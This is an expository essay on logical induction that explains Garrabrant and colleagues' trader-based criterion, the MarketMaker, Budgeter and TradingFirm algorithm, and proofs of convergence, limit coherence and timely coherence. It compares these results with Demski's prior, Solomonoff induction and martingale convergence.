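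Garrabrant and colleagues argue for the criterion on the grounds that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic and the reasoner's prices never come to reflect it, some trader can use the method to exploit the reasoner. A reasoner that meets the criterion therefore has to learn every such pattern. Traders represent methods of finding fault with a set of credences, so the argument does not depend on anyone actually offering bets. A trader's unlimited gains show that a fault is detectable and permanent.

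Personal Probabilism could not explain why a credence of 0.9 in A is better than one of 0.01 when nine out of ten similar programs output 0. The new criterion explains this indirectly. Suppose the reasoner meets a new program of this kind every day and always gives "it outputs 0" a credence of 0.01. A trader can then buy a ticket on each program for 0.01 and receive 0.90 on average. If the trader limits how many unsettled tickets it holds at any time, its risk stays bounded while its gains grow forever. The criterion therefore rules out a credence of 0.01 for every program in the series, although it still allows that credence for A alone.

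### Prices at which a trader cannot gain

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by describing an algorithm with three parts, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker sets prices that leave one given trader almost no chance of gain. It can do so because the trader submits a formula instead of fixed orders. MarketMaker receives the formula before setting the day's prices, so it can compute what the trader would buy or sell at any prices.

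The case of a single sentence is simple. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a game in which a forecaster announces a probability, a sceptic bets against it, and the forecaster knows beforehand how the sceptic's bet will depend on the probability. If the bet varies continuously, the forecaster can always avoid losing:

- If there is a probability at which the sceptic would bet nothing, the forecaster announces it.
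- If the sceptic would bet on the event at every probability, the forecaster announces 1.
- If the sceptic would bet against the event at every probability, the forecaster announces 0.

These are the only cases because a trader's order changes continuously with the price, so it cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. If a trader's order for A is 0.8 minus the price, it orders nothing at a price of 0.8. If its order is 2 minus the price, it buys at any price, so the price must be 1. It then buys one ticket for 1.00, which can never pay more than it cost.

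With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, so MarketMaker cannot set the prices one by one. Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting all of them together:

new price = old price + number of tickets ordered,

where a result above 1 becomes 1 and a result below 0 becomes 0. It is odd to add a price to a number of tickets, but the rule pushes prices in the right direction, up for sentences the trader wants to buy and down for those it wants to sell. Brouwer's fixed point theorem applies to any continuous rule that turns each list of k numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list, and it guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged. At such a list, the trader orders nothing except tickets it buys for 1 or sells for 0. It cannot gain from these trades in any world.

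The fixed point may include irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches for a list of fractions close to it. It tries every possible list in turn until it finds one at which the trader would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n, whichever sentences are true. The search always ends, because continuity ensures that some list of fractions near the fixed point meets this condition. Each check is also finite, because the trader's orders involve finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. By any day, the trader's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

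MarketMaker checks every combination of true and false, including those that logic rules out. It therefore uses no logic, so the deductive process has to affect the prices in some other way.

### Why the orders must be continuous

Suppose a trader buys one ticket on a sentence if the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. At any price below 0.5, it gains more than 0.5 if the sentence is true, and at any other price, it gains at least 0.5 if the sentence is false. So MarketMaker cannot limit this trader's possible gain to 2⁻ⁿ.

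For some sentences, the trader's gain would be certain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 0.5", which can be written in arithmetic using techniques from Gödel's work. If the price is 0.4, the sentence is true and the trader buys a ticket worth 1 for 0.40. If the price is 0.5, the sentence is false and the trader sells a worthless ticket for 0.50. If such a sentence came up every day, the trader could exploit any reasoner.

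A continuous trader can approximate this strategy. It might order 1,000 times the difference between 0.5 and the price, up to one ticket either way. It then buys a full ticket at 0.499 and sells one at 0.501, but does nothing at exactly 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity restriction as meaning that traders can see prices only to a finite precision. Vovk and colleagues make the same point about a well-known argument by the statistician Philip Dawid, in which an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5. This seems to defeat every forecasting method. The forecasts of Vovk and colleagues approach 0.5, and an observer who can measure them only to a finite precision cannot detect anything wrong.

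Requiring continuous orders would not protect the reasoner from a trader with enough time to compute the day's prices itself. Such a trader could work out that today's price will be just under 0.5 and submit a fixed order for one ticket, which is continuous because it doesn't depend on the price. The criterion excludes these traders by limiting their computing time, so a reasoner that meets the criterion must spend longer computing its prices than efficient traders spend computing their orders.

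### Combining all the traders into one

MarketMaker deals with one trader at a time, but a logical inductor must be safe from every efficient trader. TradingFirm therefore combines these traders into a single trader that exploits the reasoner if any of them does.

If the traders' orders were simply added up, a foolish trader's losses could cancel out a clever trader's gains, and the combination would show no profit even though the clever trader was exploiting the reasoner. Budgeter prevents this by copying a trader and limiting the copy's losses to a fixed amount b in every plausible world. Suppose b is 2, and in some plausible world the trader has already lost 1.50. If today's order might lose another 1 in that world, Budgeter cuts it by half. Because the full order would have broken the limit, the copy stops trading from the next day. If the original trader always keeps its losses below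 b in every plausible world, the copy makes the same trades.

Proofs change the prices through Budgeter, which limits how much each trader can bet. Budgeter gets each day's list from the deductive process and measures possible losses only in plausible worlds. Suppose a trader has spent 1.50 on tickets for A. While A is unsettled, the trader has lost the 1.50 in some plausible world, so it is close to its limit of 2. After the process releases A, those tickets show no loss in any plausible world, and the trader can risk more on other sentences. A trader who bet the same amount against A has now lost it in every plausible world.

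TradingFirm also needs a list of all the efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues build it from a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each pair gives a trader, which runs the program on day n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid formula in that time, the trader submits it, and otherwise it trades nothing. Every efficient trader appears on this list. Trader 1 starts on day 1, trader 2 on day 2, and so on, so only n traders are active on day n. A trader that starts late misses only finitely many days of trading, which cannot turn unlimited gains into limited ones.

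Nobody can tell in advance what budget a trader needs, so TradingFirm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of

2^(−k−b),

by which TradingFirm multiplies all its orders. Trader 3 with a budget of 2, for example, has a weight of 1/32. Larger budgets have smaller weights, and the most that all the copies together can lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over every k and b, which is 2. (There are infinitely many copies, but on any given day all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect, so TradingFirm can add them up in finitely many steps.)

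Suppose trader 3 always risks less than 2 and goes on gaining without limit. When its copy has gained 640, this adds 640/32 = 20 to the combination, and the other copies can reduce the total by at most 2. When the copy has gained 6,400, the combination is ahead by at least 198. If any efficient trader exploits the reasoner, the combination does too.

### The algorithm as a whole

On each day n, TradingFirm computes the combined formula using the deductive process and the prices of earlier days. MarketMaker then finds prices at which this formula would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world, and those prices are the reasoner's credences for the day.

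If an efficient trader exploited the reasoner, the combination of traders would make unlimited gains. But MarketMaker limits the combination's total gain to 1, so no efficient trader exploits the reasoner.

The same figures show how much a trader can take before the algorithm stops it. Let G be the largest gain that the copy of trader k with budget b ever makes in a plausible world. The combination is then ahead by at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2, and this can be at most 1, so

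G ≤ 3 × 2^(k+b).

The limit is 96 for trader 3 with a budget of 2, and about 4 × 10³³ for trader 100 with a budget of 10. Both limits are finite, which is all the criterion requires. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as of theoretical interest only.

### A market with three traders

A simplified market with only three traders and two sentences shows how incoherent prices arise and why they don't last. It leaves out budgets and the weights above. Suppose the deductive process has already released "exactly one of A and B is true".

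One trader trades only in A. Its order is 0.8 minus the price of A, based on a comparison of p with similar programs. Another trades only in B, and its order is 0.6 minus the price of B. With no other traders in the market, MarketMaker sets the prices at 0.8 and 0.6, where both orders are zero. The prices sum to 1.4 because no trader's order depends on both prices.

Now add a trader who has no opinion about either sentence but knows that their prices should sum to 1. Call it the arbitrageur, the usual word for someone who profits from prices that don't fit together. If the sum exceeds 1 by an amount e, the arbitrageur sells w × e tickets on each sentence, where w measures how strongly it reacts. MarketMaker looks for prices at which the orders cancel out:

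0.8 − (price of A) = w × e, and 0.6 − (price of B) = w × e.

Adding the two equations gives 1.4 − (1 + e) = 2 × w × e, and therefore

e = 0.4/(1 + 2w).

| w | Price of A | Price of B | Excess over 1 | Arbitrageur's gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

The arbitrageur doesn't need to know what p outputs to gain every day, because it receives 1 + e for each pair of tickets and pays out only 1. If it reinvests these gains by placing larger orders, w rises and the excess shrinks. Its daily gain eventually shrinks too, because its trades remove the mismatch it profits from.

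The reasoner does not pay for the arbitrageur's gains. The orders cancel out, so the gains come from the traders who keep buying A and B at a combined price that is too high. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly describe the full algorithm as balancing prices so that the traders mostly trade with each other. The other two traders can go on losing for ever in the simplified market, but in the full algorithm Budgeter would eventually stop them.

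As w increases, the prices approach 0.6 and 0.4, the nearest pair that sums to 1. They approach that pair only because the traders in A and B react equally strongly to price. If the trader in A ordered three times as much, or 3 × (0.8 − price), the prices would approach 0.7 and 0.3, the pair that conditioning gave with the weights in the four-world table. The market therefore has no fixed rule for repairing incoherent credences. A price moves less if the traders who support it are prepared to bet more, and in the full algorithm how much they can bet depends partly on how well they have done so far.

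Before the deductive process releases "exactly one of A and B is true", there is still a plausible world where both sentences are true and the arbitrageur has to pay out 2 on each pair of tickets. It can sell only as many pairs as its budget allows in that world, so the excess may last longer. But it can start selling before the release if it is willing to take the risk.

### Sentences without a price

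In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, MarketMaker sets prices only for the finitely many sentences that appear in the day's combined orders, and every other sentence has a price of 0. The criterion would also allow a reasoner to price infinitely many sentences by some computable rule.

For almost every sentence, both the sentence and its negation have a credence of 0. If no trader orders tickets on "p(1,000,000)=0" or its negation on day 1, their credences add up to 0 instead of 1, which is further from coherence than credences of 0.8 and 0.6. The same is true of infinitely many other pairs, and infinitely many theorems have a credence of 0. This happens every day because each day's list is finite. On the view that rational credences are coherent at every moment, a reasoner who follows this algorithm is never rational.

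The definition of exploitation treats these zeros as prices like any others, not as the absence of an opinion. On day 1, a trader could ask for a ticket on "X or not-X" for some unlisted sentence X, pay nothing, and hold something worth 1 in every plausible world. It could do the same with a different sentence the next day. This is not exploitation, because every efficient trader has a number on TradingFirm's list and joins the combination on the day with that number. Trader 500 can collect free tickets for 499 days, but on day 500 it joins and MarketMaker must account for its orders. From then on, the limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) applies to its gains.

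## Why the credences settle down and become coherent in the limit

A logical inductor's credences converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability. Both properties follow from the logical induction criterion, which directly limits only what traders can gain. Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property by contradiction. They suppose that the credences lack it, then describe an efficient trader that would exploit the logical inductor. The criterion rules out such a trader, so the credences must have the property.

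### A trader that profits from indecision

Suppose a logical inductor's credence in a sentence X keeps swinging forever between values below 0.4 and values above 0.6. A trader can buy one ticket on X whenever the price is below 0.4 and sell it once the price is above 0.6. This gains at least 0.20 per swing, so after 5,000 swings the trader is at least 1,000 ahead. Its gains grow without limit while its net loss never exceeds 0.40, so it exploits the inductor.

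The same argument works for any other pair of levels. If a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 does not converge, it must fall below one level and rise above a higher one infinitely often, though the two levels may be as close as 0.5001 and 0.5002. Some trader has those two levels built into it. We don't need to identify that trader, because the criterion rules out exploitation by any of them.

A rigorous proof needs two changes. Orders must vary continuously with the price, but this trader jumps from buying nothing to buying a whole ticket as the price falls past 0.40. The revised trader starts buying when the price falls below 0.45 and gradually increases its order to a whole ticket at 0.40. It sells in the same gradual way between 0.55 and 0.60.

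The trader must also cap its holdings. If it bought a ticket on every cheap day, longer and longer dips could put ever larger sums at stake, and it would no longer count as exploiting the reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore make the trader keep track of its holdings and never own more than one ticket. When it buys, it buys a share of whatever is missing from a full ticket, and when it sells, it sells a share of what it has. One swing might go like this:

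| Price of X | Trade | Ticket held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | buys 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.17 |
| 0.43 | buys 0.24 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| 0.38 | buys 0.36 | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| 0.50 | none | 1.00 | −0.41 |
| 0.58 | sells 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| 0.61 | sells 0.40 | 0 | +0.18 |

The trader always buys below 0.45 and sells above 0.55, so it gains at least 0.10 on each complete swing. This gain is in cash and does not depend on whether X is true. The proof therefore does not use the deductive process, and it covers sentences that the process will never prove or disprove.

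The theorem allows a very large, though finite, number of swings. Suppose this trader is number 20 on TradingFirm's list. Under the earlier limit on gains, its copy with a budget of 2 can gain at most 3 × 2²², or about 12.6 million. At 0.10 per swing, the credence could swing between 0.4 and 0.6 about 126 million times before it has to settle.

### Three conditions for coherence

The limit credence in a sentence is the value to which the reasoner's credence in it converges. To show that the limit credences are coherent, Garrabrant and colleagues use a 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman, by which it is enough to check three conditions:

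- Every sentence that the theory proves has a limit credence of 1.
- Every sentence that the theory disproves has a limit credence of 0.
- If the theory proves that X and Y are not both true, the limit credence in "X or Y" is the sum of the limit credences in X and Y.

For each way of breaking a condition, there is a trader that makes the same small profit every day:

| Limit credences | What the trader does each day | Approximate daily gain |
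|---|---|---|
| 0.9 in a theorem | buys a ticket on it | 0.10 |
| 0.1 in a disproved sentence | sells a ticket on it | 0.10 |
| 0.5 in X, 0.4 in Y, 0.7 in "X or Y" | buys "X or Y", sells X and Y | 0.20 |
| 0.5 in X, 0.4 in Y, 1 in "X or Y" | sells "X or Y", buys X and Y | 0.10 |

The last two rows assume that the theory proves X and Y are mutually exclusive. In the third row, the trader buys a ticket on "X or Y" for 0.70 and sells tickets on X and on Y for a total of 0.90. If either X or Y is true, the trader collects 1 on the ticket it bought and pays 1 on one of those it sold. If neither is true, no ticket pays out, so the trader keeps the 0.20 difference in every case.

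These traders must wait until the deductive process has released enough to establish the logical facts they rely on, and until the prices are close enough to their limits that the gap between the prices will not close. The second condition assumes that prices converge, so convergence has to be proved first. Both waits are finite, so a trader can have its starting day built in, and it needs very little computing time after that.

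In the running example, the deductive process releases "exactly one of A and B is true" on day 10. It follows that "A or B" is a theorem, so its limit credence is 1, and that A and B cannot both be true. By the third condition, the limit credences of A and B then add up to 1. A reasoner that kept credences of 0.8 and 0.6 forever would break this condition.

For this pair, however, the third condition is redundant in the limit. The process releases A on day 41, so the other two conditions already require limit credences of 1 in A and 0 in B, which add up to 1. The condition on sums matters in the limit only when the theory leaves some of the sentences undecided.

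### Uncertainty that never goes away

A completion of a theory assigns true or false to every sentence in a way that makes all the theorems true and respects logic. Peano arithmetic has many completions, which all agree about p(7) and every digit of pi but disagree about independent sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limit credences form a probability distribution over the completions, so the limit credence in a sentence is the total probability of the completions that make it true. The four-world table had the same form, but it included worlds that the reasoner would later rule out, whereas only the completions remain in the limit.

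Goodstein's theorem is true in some completions of Peano arithmetic and false in others. The completions that make it false describe number systems with extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorems of Peano arithmetic don't determine which completion describes the ordinary numbers, so a logical inductor given only those theorems might settle on a credence of 0.9 or 0.3 in Goodstein's theorem. Its credence in the negation would settle at 0.1 or 0.7, respectively.

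The limit credence is above 0 for any sentence the theory does not disprove and below 1 for any sentence it does not prove, so the credence in a sentence the theory leaves undecided cannot settle at 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. If the credence in a sentence the theory does not disprove went to 0, the trader described earlier, which buys another ticket each time the price halves, would exploit the reasoner.

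If the theory disproves the sentence, then from some day on it is true in no plausible world, and the trader loses its stake. The credence in a disproved sentence can therefore go to 0 without any trader exploiting the reasoner. A similar trader, which sells tickets as the price climbs towards 1, keeps the credence from going to 1 unless the theory proves the sentence.

Non-dogmatism does not rule out a limit credence of one in a billion. Garrabrant and colleagues give a lower bound that depends on how complicated the sentence is. If k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence, and the theory doesn't disprove it, the limit credence is at least

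C × 2^(−k),

where C is a positive number that is the same for all sentences. Each extra bit halves the guaranteed minimum.

This is not enough for a theory with infinitely many axioms, because a reasoner could find each axiom plausible and still give no credence to all of them together. For example, if its limit credence in each new axiom were 1/2 given the earlier ones, its credence in the first 20 together would be about one in a million, and its credence in the first n would approach 0 as n grew. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can list the axioms, and they are consistent with a logical inductor's own theory, then the inductor's limit credence in the first n axioms together stays above some fixed positive number, however large n is. A logical inductor that starts with only the rules of logic therefore gives some credence to all of standard set theory, provided set theory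 is consistent.

### How little limit coherence demands

One very simple reasoner fails to become coherent in the limit. It gives every sentence a credence of 0 until the deductive process releases it, and 1 from then on. This works for A and B, which end at 1 and 0, and in general the reasoner meets Gaifman's conditions on theorems and disproved sentences. But if X is independent, the process never releases X or its negation, so both stay at 0. "X or not-X" is a theorem and ends at 1, whereas the credences in its two parts add up to 0. A trader could get a ticket on each part for free every day and gain 1 a day.

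Other methods do achieve coherence in the limit, including one published four years before logical induction. Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) defines a prior, or initial set of credences, by building a theory at random. The procedure draws sentences one at a time, and is more likely to draw short ones. It keeps each sentence that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences already kept, and discards the rest. The credence in X is the probability that X is true in the resulting theory. If X and not-X were the only sentences that mattered, and the procedure were twice as likely to draw X because it is shorter, the credence in X would be 2/3.

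Every run of the procedure leads to a completion, so the credences are coherent. No program can carry out the procedure exactly, because there is no general way to check whether sentences are consistent, but a program can approximate the credences more and more closely.

*Logical Prior Probability* also explains why Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s would not have been enough. Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence of bits by considering every program that could have printed it, with more weight on shorter programs. To apply this to logic, we would let the nth bit stand for the truth of the nth sentence. But these programs must print their bits in order, and a program that searches for proofs finds theorems out of order. It might search forever for a proof or disproof of the fifth sentence and never print the sixth bit.

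Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Demski's algorithm already had limit coherence. They think the main appeal of logical induction is how soon the credences become reasonable, whereas limit coherence puts no bound on how long credences take to become coherent. The reasoner that gives both A and B a credence of 1 until it has run p could still be coherent in the limit, even if running p took a billion days.

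Coherence also does not guarantee that the limit credences predict well. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version of Demski's prior that draws programs instead of sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this version does not predict observations as well as Solomonoff's method does, although the argument is only a sketch with an admitted gap. The prior is coherent whether or not the argument succeeds. Garrabrant and colleagues do prove a guarantee of good prediction for logical inductors. If the language includes symbols for observations that the theory does not constrain, the limit credence in any finite string of observations is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it.

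### Convergence for a reasoner who only conditions

Reasoners who change their credences only by conditioning on evidence also have a guarantee of convergence, but of a different kind. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 0.7 in A and is about to run p. It thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its credence will go to 1 and a 0.3 chance that it will go to 0, so the average of its possible future credences equals its present credence of 0.7. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. By a classic theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1.

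Brian Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) applies theorems of this kind to Richard Jeffrey's more flexible view of learning, on which people may change their credences without becoming certain of any evidence. In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006), Skyrms derives the martingale property from the coherence of a person's credences over time, without assuming any particular rule for changing them. Zabell's *It All Adds Up* (2002) also establishes convergence on Jeffrey's view without using a trader who waits for prices to swing.

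The weakness of this guarantee lies in the words "with probability 1", because the probability is the reasoner's own. Suppose someone is sure that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and begins with a credence of 1/2 in each. Every head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and every tail halves them, so the odds after any number of tosses are

2^(heads − tails) to 1.

This person is certain that their credences will settle, and they will if either hypothesis is right. But if the coin is fair, heads will lead by three infinitely often, and so will tails. The credence in 2/3 will be 8/9 each time heads leads by three and 1/9 each time tails does, so it will never settle.

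The person could have included a fair coin among their hypotheses, or even spread their credence evenly over every possible bias. With the even spread, their credences would settle for a coin with any fixed bias. But they would not settle if the coin landed heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. About 5/6 of all the tosses would be heads by the end of each long run of heads, and about 1/6 by the end of each run of tails, so the credence that the coin favours heads would swing between nearly 1 and nearly 0. The person could add this pattern to their hypotheses too, but the guarantee would still cover only what they had taken seriously in advance.

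The same thing can happen in mathematics. Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 1/2 in an independent sentence X and conditions on each new theorem it learns. Let S be a theorem that it has not seen proved and to which it gives a credence of 1/2 whether or not X is true. A mathematician publishes a proof of "if X, then S". The reasoner rules out the case where X is true and S is false, which had a quarter of the weight, and its credence in X falls to 1/3. The mathematician then proves "if not-X, then T" for another such theorem T. This removes half of the weight on not-X, and the credence in X returns to 1/2.

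Both implications are theorems only because S and T are, and neither has any bearing on X. But as long as the mathematician has more such theorems, they can keep moving the credence between 1/2 and 1/3. The martingale theorem still holds, because the reasoner's initial credence that the implications in the first k rounds would all be true was only 2^(−k), so the reasoner gave an endless run of such proofs probability 0.

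A logical inductor's credence in X converges whatever the deductive process releases. If the credence kept swinging between 1/3 and 1/2, a trader could forever buy shares of X when it was below 0.36 and sell them when it was above 0.47. So the logical inductor must eventually stop responding to the proofs that cause the swings, even though conditioning on them would still move its credence.

The swings are a fault by the logical induction criterion, because the trader risks less than 0.36 and its gains have no limit. Someone who favours conditioning can object that they are not a fault by the standard of Dutch books, because the trader has no sure gain. It might buy a ticket at 1/3 and never see the price recover.

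## How sums come right before the answers are known

Limit coherence allows a reasoner to give both A and B a credence of 1 until the day it finishes running p. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that it does not help to require every sentence with a proof of length n or less to have credence 1 by day n. If the shortest proof that settles p(7) has a million characters, this rule puts no restriction on A or B before day 1,000,000, even though the reasoner could have seen much earlier that only one of them can be true.

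The logical induction criterion can rule out such a delay if it recurs over an endless series of sentence pairs, but not if it happens with only one pair, because the criterion allows finite losses.

### The nth sentence on the nth day

Suppose each input n has its own pair of sentences, "p(n)=0" and "p(n)=1", and that p runs so slowly that the deductive process releases its output on input n only on day 2ⁿ. A reasoner gives both sentences in every pair a credence of 1 until that day. The total credence in each pair is then as follows:

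| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | **2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** | 2 | 1 |

Every row ends at 1, as limit coherence requires. But the bold diagonal, which gives the total for pair n on day n, is always 2. The reasoner never generalizes from the pairs it has seen settled to the next one.

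Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the diagonal as their test. Let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be a series of sentences that an efficient program can list, and let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be a similar series of numbers between 0 and 1. Write Prₙ for the reasoner's credences on day n. The reasoner assigns these numbers to these sentences *in a timely manner* if

Prₙ(Xₙ) − qₙ tends to 0 as n grows.

For any margin, such as 0.01, there is a day after which the credence in the nth sentence on day n is always within that margin of its target. The definition sets no limit on how late that day may be.

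An efficient program has to write the sentences down, but not find out whether they are true. It can write "p(1,000)=0" quickly even if p needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to produce the output.

The choice to check the nth sentence on the nth day makes little difference. If a program can efficiently list X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, another can efficiently list only the even-numbered sentences. The nth sentence on the shorter list is X₂ₙ, so a guarantee that holds for every efficient list also covers sentence 2n on day n. The same reasoning works for the sentences whose numbers are squares, where sentence 1,000,000 comes up on day 1,000.

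### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

The simplest guarantee of this kind is *provability induction*. If an efficient program lists only theorems, a logical inductor's credence in the nth one on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. If the program lists only sentences the theory disproves, the credence tends to 0.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the program to the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often produced brilliant results without rigorous proofs, and the reasoner to his colleague G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy begins to trust new ones, even when their proofs are far beyond him.

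Suppose instead that the credence in the nth theorem on day n is 0.90 or less infinitely often. A trader can buy one ticket at such a price, wait until it is worth 1 in every plausible world, and then buy the next ticket priced at 0.90 or less. The trader gains at least 0.10 each time and never has more than 0.90 at risk, so its gains grow without limit.

The sums may come right very slowly. If the price is always 0.90 and the deductive process releases the nth theorem on day 2ⁿ, the trader buys tickets on days 1, 2, 4 and 16. The last of these matures on day 65,536, when the trader's total gain reaches 0.40. The next ticket it buys matures on a day whose number has 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this trader because it makes the proof easy, and they note that a cleverer one could exploit the same prices faster.

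The trader also has to check whether a ticket has matured, which may take more time than an efficient trader has. On day n it therefore runs the check for a limited number of steps and treats the ticket as not yet matured unless the check confirms that it has. This can delay reinvestment, but it never causes the trader to reinvest too early.

### Totals that tend to 1

Provability induction does not apply to a series such as "p(1)=0", "p(2)=0", "p(3)=0", because some of these sentences are theorems and others are false. The main result about temporary incoherence concerns the whole pair. Suppose efficient programs list k series of sentences, and for every n the theory proves that exactly one of the k sentences numbered n is true. For a logical inductor,

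Prₙ(1st sentence in group n) + … + Prₙ(kth sentence in group n) tends to 1.

On day n, the trader used in the proof checks the prices of the sentences in group n. If they add up to more than 1, it sells a ticket on each sentence, and if they add up to less than 1, it buys one on each. If the prices of "p(n)=0" and "p(n)=1" are 0.8 and 0.6, it gains 0.40 once the deductive process has released enough to show that exactly one of them is true, even if the output of p is not yet known.

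If the total on the diagonal were more than 0.05 away from 1 infinitely often, this trader would gain at least 0.05 infinitely often at limited risk. The criterion rules that out, and the same argument works for any other margin.

The arbitrageur in the three-trader market already had proof that exactly one of A and B was true. This trader bets on a pair before any such proof exists, and the reasoner doesn't need to be told that the bet is good. The full algorithm includes traders who treat all sorts of sentences as mutually exclusive. One might assume that "p(n)=0" and "p(n+1)=0" are never both true. If they often are, it will lose its budget as the outputs come in. The trader who relies on a real pattern keeps gaining, so its orders gain influence over the prices of new pairs.

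### Profitable trades that take too long

A trader may fail to exploit the reasoner even if all its trades eventually make a profit. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader spends 1 every day on tickets, and the tickets it buys on day n rise in price to 2 on day 4n. By day 400 it has spent 400 and received 200 for the tickets from the first 100 days. By day 4,000 it is down by 2,000 in cash, and if its remaining tickets are worthless in some plausible world, its net worth in that world is −2,000. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not count as exploiting the reasoner.

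The solution is to shrink each new trade when many old ones are still open. If the trader's open trades add up to 0.7 of a unit, it makes the next one at 0.3 of its full size. Its open trades then never total more than one unit, which limits the possible loss. Since every trade eventually closes, the trader can keep making new ones and gaining from them indefinitely.

Garrabrant and colleagues generalize this in a lemma. Roughly, if an efficient method keeps finding trades that are each guaranteed to return at least some fixed fraction of the amount traded, the size of those trades must shrink to 0. For the trader who watches the totals, this means large mispricings must eventually stop appearing on the diagonal.

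### A program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2

The theorem requires a proof for each group that exactly one of its sentences is true, but not a general proof covering every group. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a slow program, here called r, that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the theory cannot prove that it always does.

Such programs are easy to construct. Given n, the program could search every proof of up to n characters in Peano arithmetic for a proof that 0=1. If it found one, it would output 3. Otherwise it would do some long calculation and output the remainder after dividing the result by 3. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program never outputs 3, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. Such a proof would establish its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

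For any particular n, though, running r on n yields a proof that the output is 0, 1 or 2. The sentences "r(1) is 0, 1 or 2", "r(2) is 0, 1 or 2" and so on are therefore all theorems, and a program can list them quickly. By provability induction, the credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to 1. A logical inductor's limit credence is below 1 for any sentence the theory does not prove, so its credence in the general claim about all inputs does not tend to 1.

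Now take the separate sentences "r(n)=0", "r(n)=1" and "r(n)=2". Exactly one of them is true for each n, so their credences on day n have a total that tends to 1. This can happen long before the reasoner has any idea which one is true. Suppose r outputs 0 half the time, 1 in 30% of cases and 2 in 20%, and that it outputs 2 more often when another program, h, outputs 17. For some large n, the reasoner's credences might change like this:

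| What the reasoner has learned about input n | r(n)=0 | r(n)=1 | r(n)=2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the usual frequencies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| h(n)=17 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| r(n)=2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the first two rows, no credence is near 0 or 1, but the total is already right. The theorem guarantees only the totals in the last column, and only approximately. Credences of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 in the first row would have the same total, so the theorem doesn't explain why they would be worse.

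### Three true sentences out of seven

A total of 1 is one of many relations that logic can impose on sentences. *Affine Coherence*, the general theorem, covers any relation that can be written as a linear inequality. Let Lₙ be a sum of the form

c₀ + c₁ × (1st sentence in group n) + … + cₖ × (kth sentence in group n),

where each c is a number. In a completion of the theory, true sentences count as 1 and false ones as 0, which gives Lₙ a value. Replacing the sentences by the reasoner's credences in them gives Lₙ a value on any given day. If Lₙ is at least a in every completion and for every n, then its value by the credences on day n may fall below a only by an amount that tends to 0. The same goes for an upper limit b.

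This covers the rule that a sentence should not have a higher credence than anything it implies. "p(n)=0" implies "p(n) is even", so if Lₙ is the second sentence minus the first, its value is at least 0 in every completion. A logical inductor could have credences of 0.8 in "p(n)=0" and 0.7 in "p(n) is even" for some values of n, but a gap of 0.1 in that direction cannot keep appearing on the diagonal.

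Garrabrant and colleagues also imagine groups of seven sentences in which exactly three are true, though it is hard to tell which. The credences in each group should add up to 3. A reasoner might start with credences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it then finds that the first sentence is false, that credence drops to 0 and the others have to rise by a total of 0.9, perhaps to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Further discoveries may raise the credence in one sentence because a likely sentence implies it, or lower the credence in another because it implies something unlikely, but the total stays close to 3.

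The theorem also applies to relations that logic does not impose. Suppose all the sentences in a series are independent, and the limit credence in each is between 0.3 and 0.4. Logic allows any values between 0 and 1, but the credences on the diagonal still approach the narrower range.

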